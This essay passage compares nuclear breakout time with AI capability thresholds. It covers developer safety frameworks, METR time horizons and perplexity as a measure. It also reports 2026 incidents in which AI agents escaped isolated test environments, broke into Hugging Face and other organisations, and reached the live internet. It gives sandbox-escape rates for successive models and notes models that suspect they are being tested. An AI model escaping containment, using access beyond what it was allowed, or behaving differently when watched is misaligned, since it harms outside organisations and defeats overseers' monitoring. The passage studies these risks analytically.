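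Copying is a more serious problem. A country that wants to give another a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel or centrifuges, which others may notice. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a company releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. The September proposal would count breakout time from whatever is already public and tighten chip limits after each new release. That makes the estimate more accurate, but each release can only shorten the time, and inspectors cannot collect the copies.

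Klyman and Piliero also stress that private companies lead the field. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. That count includes many models well below the frontier, and the few companies that train the largest models rely on data centres that governments can find. But an agreement would have to bind companies as well as the governments that signed it, and those companies would have strong reasons to look for loopholes.

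Another objection from AI Frontiers is that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. If no single level of AI performance is decisive, nobody can say when a breakout is complete. Gan models two equal rivals, where the danger is that one gains a decisive lead, not that one catches up, and his results depend heavily on how long that lead must be. If six months is decisive, no agreement is supportable at his baseline monitoring cost. If it takes twelve months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8. The problem is milder for nuclear analysts, who disagree about when Pakistan acquired the bomb but at least use a common quantity of material in their calculations. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might create a sharp threshold, though they call the concept ambiguous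 and unproven.

Governments might also miss that line if it exists. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some American officials still refused at first to believe it. The arrival of superintelligence would leave no such trace, and governments might recognise it only gradually.

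An agreement based on breakout time would aim to give warning before a state built a dangerous AI system, so inspectors would monitor chips and training runs, as they monitored uranium and centrifuges in Iran. But in the nuclear case, governments could also check their estimates independently, because air samples showed when a state had built a nuclear device. Without a comparable check, an AI agency could track every declared chip for years and not learn that it had set the limit too high.

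## AI capability thresholds compared with breakout time

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have set their own capability thresholds without waiting for a treaty. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it must add safeguards or halt. Developers rate their new models against these thresholds and publish the ratings, so outsiders can compare the ratings with later events.

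### An ability, a test and a safeguard

An AI capability threshold is part of a conditional promise. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, should be an ability that could plausibly lead to tens of billions of dollars or more in damage and that needs safeguards which are hard to prepare. Cheap, quick safeguards don't need a tripwire, because a company can adopt them as soon as the risk seems plausible. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind, but Karnofsky noted that they gave little explanation of how they had chosen the thresholds.

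For each area of risk in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes how severe harm could come about and sets a measurable threshold. OpenAI defines High as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

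On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

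Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because some of these flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. As safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added monitors that can stop its work, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

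Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, according to their system card (the safety document published with a model) dated 1 September 2026.

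CB-2 used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, part of a database that tracks company policies, records that the threshold now depends on whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it under "updated" thresholds, along with a change to the one for automated AI research. CB-2 ratings from different years may therefore not be based on quite the same standard, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity has stayed the same since the late 1970s.

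### Where a model stands and how long remains

A threshold rating describes what a model can do when the developer tests it, just as "Iran has uranium enriched to 60 percent" describes a nuclear program at one point in time. Breakout time also estimates how long the remaining work would take, and that estimate requires a rate of progress. For AI, analysts have to extrapolate the rate from earlier models.

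The time between OpenAI's cyber ratings can be measured only in hindsight. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it confirmed the rating 25 days later. The step from High to Critical took about seven months. Nobody could have predicted that from the High rating alone, and the next step up in another area might take three months or three years.

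The response was not ready in advance either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. But a developer, unlike a government watching a foreign enrichment plant, can pause the work it is monitoring. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

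The second threshold proposed in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does include a time. The paper reports the conclusions of a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. AI agents would cross the threshold if they could quickly, for example within a year, make themselves or other AI systems capable of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

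This is close to a breakout time, since it specifies the end point, the resources and the period. But unlike for enrichment, there is no formula, so nobody can calculate the months from a model's test scores. Clymer and colleagues are also unsure whether such rapid improvement will ever happen. They offer their thresholds to help researchers and policymakers agree on the risks, not as triggers for action.

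### Safety margins and the growth they assume

A developer can allow for the unknown interval by setting an alert below the danger level and retesting often. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the alert roughly a sixfold increase in "effective compute" below the danger level. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The policy also required new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months.

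The warning time this gave depended on how fast effective compute grew. If it grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. If a model passes the alert level just after one test and the next test is three months later, about six months remain before it reaches the danger level. If compute grows a hundredfold a year, the same increase takes less than five months, and less than two remain after the three-month wait. These figures assume that abilities improve fairly smoothly with compute. A sudden jump could carry a model past both levels between tests.

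OpenAI has used a safety margin that doesn't require estimating a growth rate. In late 2025, it wrote that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. This avoids a late alert at that level, but it means preparing safeguards for some models that don't need them. The approach would fail only if a model went from below High to Critical in one step. OpenAI now also ties its checks to stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The time between reviews depends on how long each stage lasts, so OpenAI relies on isolation and continuous monitoring between them.

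Progress in AI has been fast enough to make such margins short. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by others put the doubling time at around four months.

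Suppose a developer decides that a certain horizon would be dangerous and sets its alert at a quarter of that horizon, two doublings below it. The table shows the resulting margin and how much of it remains if the next test comes three months after the model passes the alert level.

| Doubling time | Margin (months) | Left after a three-month wait (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 8 | 5 |
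| 7 months | 14 | 11 |

None of these is enough if, as Clymer and colleagues estimate, most safety practices need over two years of preparation. With a doubling time of four months, a two-year margin is six doublings, so the alert would have to be set at 1/64 of the danger level. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have to be set at about 1/300. Models that nobody considers dangerous would set off such an alert. Developers would have to start on the slowest safeguards long before any test showed a need for them, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

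Developers can also gain time by slowing down. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At a doubling time of four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also called for rules that would block models from passing certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

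### A common scale without a known danger level

Rules of that kind need a measure that applies to every developer. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next small piece of a text it has not seen. A lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

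Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to pass it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A second OpenAI statement from the same month, *People must remain in control of the future*, also ties the first threshold to monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Perplexity, like the percentage of U-235, is a single number that tracks progress towards something dangerous, but physicists know what uranium at 90 percent can be used for. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would be like an enrichment limit set before anyone knew how much enrichment a bomb required.

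The measure also misses some progress, because training a model to reason through a problem before answering makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures, but objects that it covers only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Developers also use different test data, so their figures are not yet comparable. Even so, a number that outsiders could check would be better than thresholds that each company writes and judges for itself.

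### From a model's knowledge to harm by a novice

A capability rating, like an estimate of enrichment time, covers only part of the path to harm. In the threat behind CB-1, a person without specialist training uses a model to make a biological weapon. The model must have useful knowledge, and the person must obtain it despite the safeguards, carry out the laboratory work, and avoid detection throughout. The weapon must then cause serious harm despite the public health response.

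Developers have tested the knowledge most. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that their tests, such as answering questions about weapons, were far easier than guiding an amateur through the work. More recent tests are harder. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 to produce research plans within 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Expert teams took part in the exercise, so it bears more on CB-2 than on what a novice could do.

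Better safeguards can reduce a model's danger to the public without changing its capability rating. Anthropic's widely available model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing, while Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust.

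In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. Each group had about 77 people. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95 percent of the AI group did not finish. Because so few participants succeeded, it is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from a drop of nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would almost double the rate. The participants also worked on a stand-in for only part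 of the process, so the trial can't show how often someone would complete the rest.

The models in the trial were also about a year older than those that Anthropic rated as meeting CB-1 in September 2026. The rating and the trial are consistent, because the newer models may help novices more, and because a developer may rate a model as dangerous based on its knowledge alone. Repeating the trial with current models would help distinguish between these explanations, but by October 2026 no one appeared to have published such a trial. Researchers cannot ethically test the last links in the chain, just as no government would order a dash for a bomb to check an estimate of breakout time.

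### When a test reaches its ceiling

METR's time horizons were a useful guide to the rate of progress until models became too good for the tasks. METR's January 2026 table gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, METR could say only "at least 16 hours". It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100.

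When a model exceeds METR's ceiling, evaluators can set a minimum for its time horizon but not a maximum. Analysts of Iran have a similar problem with a stockpile that inspectors can no longer visit, because they know the longest that breakout could take but not the shortest. In both cases, the danger could be greater than the known limit suggests.

Nuclear inspectors need access, whereas METR can already run the models but needs longer tasks to test them on. These tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to find out how long a skilled person takes to complete them. According to WPXI, METR has also reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

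This evidence is harder to compare with a threshold. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. Mowshowitz argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for automated research, although the estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. On biological weapons, he agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic does not state what result would have met that threshold. Outsiders therefore have no equivalent of the significant quantity to check a CB-2 result against.

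Karnofsky anticipated that developers would run out of practical tests, and proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within about a year. One example is testing whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model passes, no practical test is left that could show it to be safe, so the developer should assume that it may have the dangerous ability and act accordingly. OpenAI followed a similar rule on 7 August, when it decided to pause some work on Astra because it could no longer rule out a Critical rating.

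### Whether the incidents of 2026 are outcome data

Nuclear analysts have no completed breakout to study, but AI models broke into real organisations in 2026. The table compares the main incidents with the capability ratings in force at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Relevant rating | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | High was the highest cyber rating OpenAI had given | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks |
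| Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during tests since April | "Very low" alignment risk for Fable 5 | Anthropic raised the risk to "low" for its next models |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training reached the live internet | Critical for Astra, since 1 September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July attack and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for stronger safeguards. Astra took no part in the attack, and its rating came from separate tests.

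OpenAI defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that can develop attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with a stealthy intrusion. The July break-in at a real company is the kind of event a High rating is meant to warn of, so it doesn't show that the cyber ratings were wrong. The attack provides little evidence about whether OpenAI had drawn the line between High and Critical in the right place.

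Events did test Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5. Six days later Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins, one of which involved Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. In the September system card, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to increased uncertainty after such disclosures. Events had led Anthropic to correct a published rating within six weeks, which has never happened with an estimate of Iran's breakout time.

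The incidents are most informative about detection. In July, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape from their isolated environment and the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It later ran new monitors on the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. An alert at that point would have left more than a day to respond before the break-in. OpenAI built the monitors knowing what had happened, so the replay may overstate how well they would have worked. The September incident was a fairer test, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

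These events don't give a reliable rate. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the July attack, but they were working together, so the attack counts as one event rather than 700. The companies also changed their training and safeguards after each incident, which makes earlier cases a poor guide to later models. None of the incidents caused harm on the scale that the thresholds are meant to prevent, so the last step, to harm on that scale, remains untested.

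More capable models do not necessarily break out more often. In a simulation based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and OpenAI reports that the more capable Astra never did. Anthropic tested its models in an isolated environment that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside that environment in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. A capability threshold would not reflect this improvement, just as breakout time does not reflect a government's decision not to build a weapon.

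But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Analysts of Iran similarly worried that a plant might run differently when inspectors were away. Some of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent may therefore come from models recognising a test, and records of their behaviour in ordinary use would be better evidence than another simulation.
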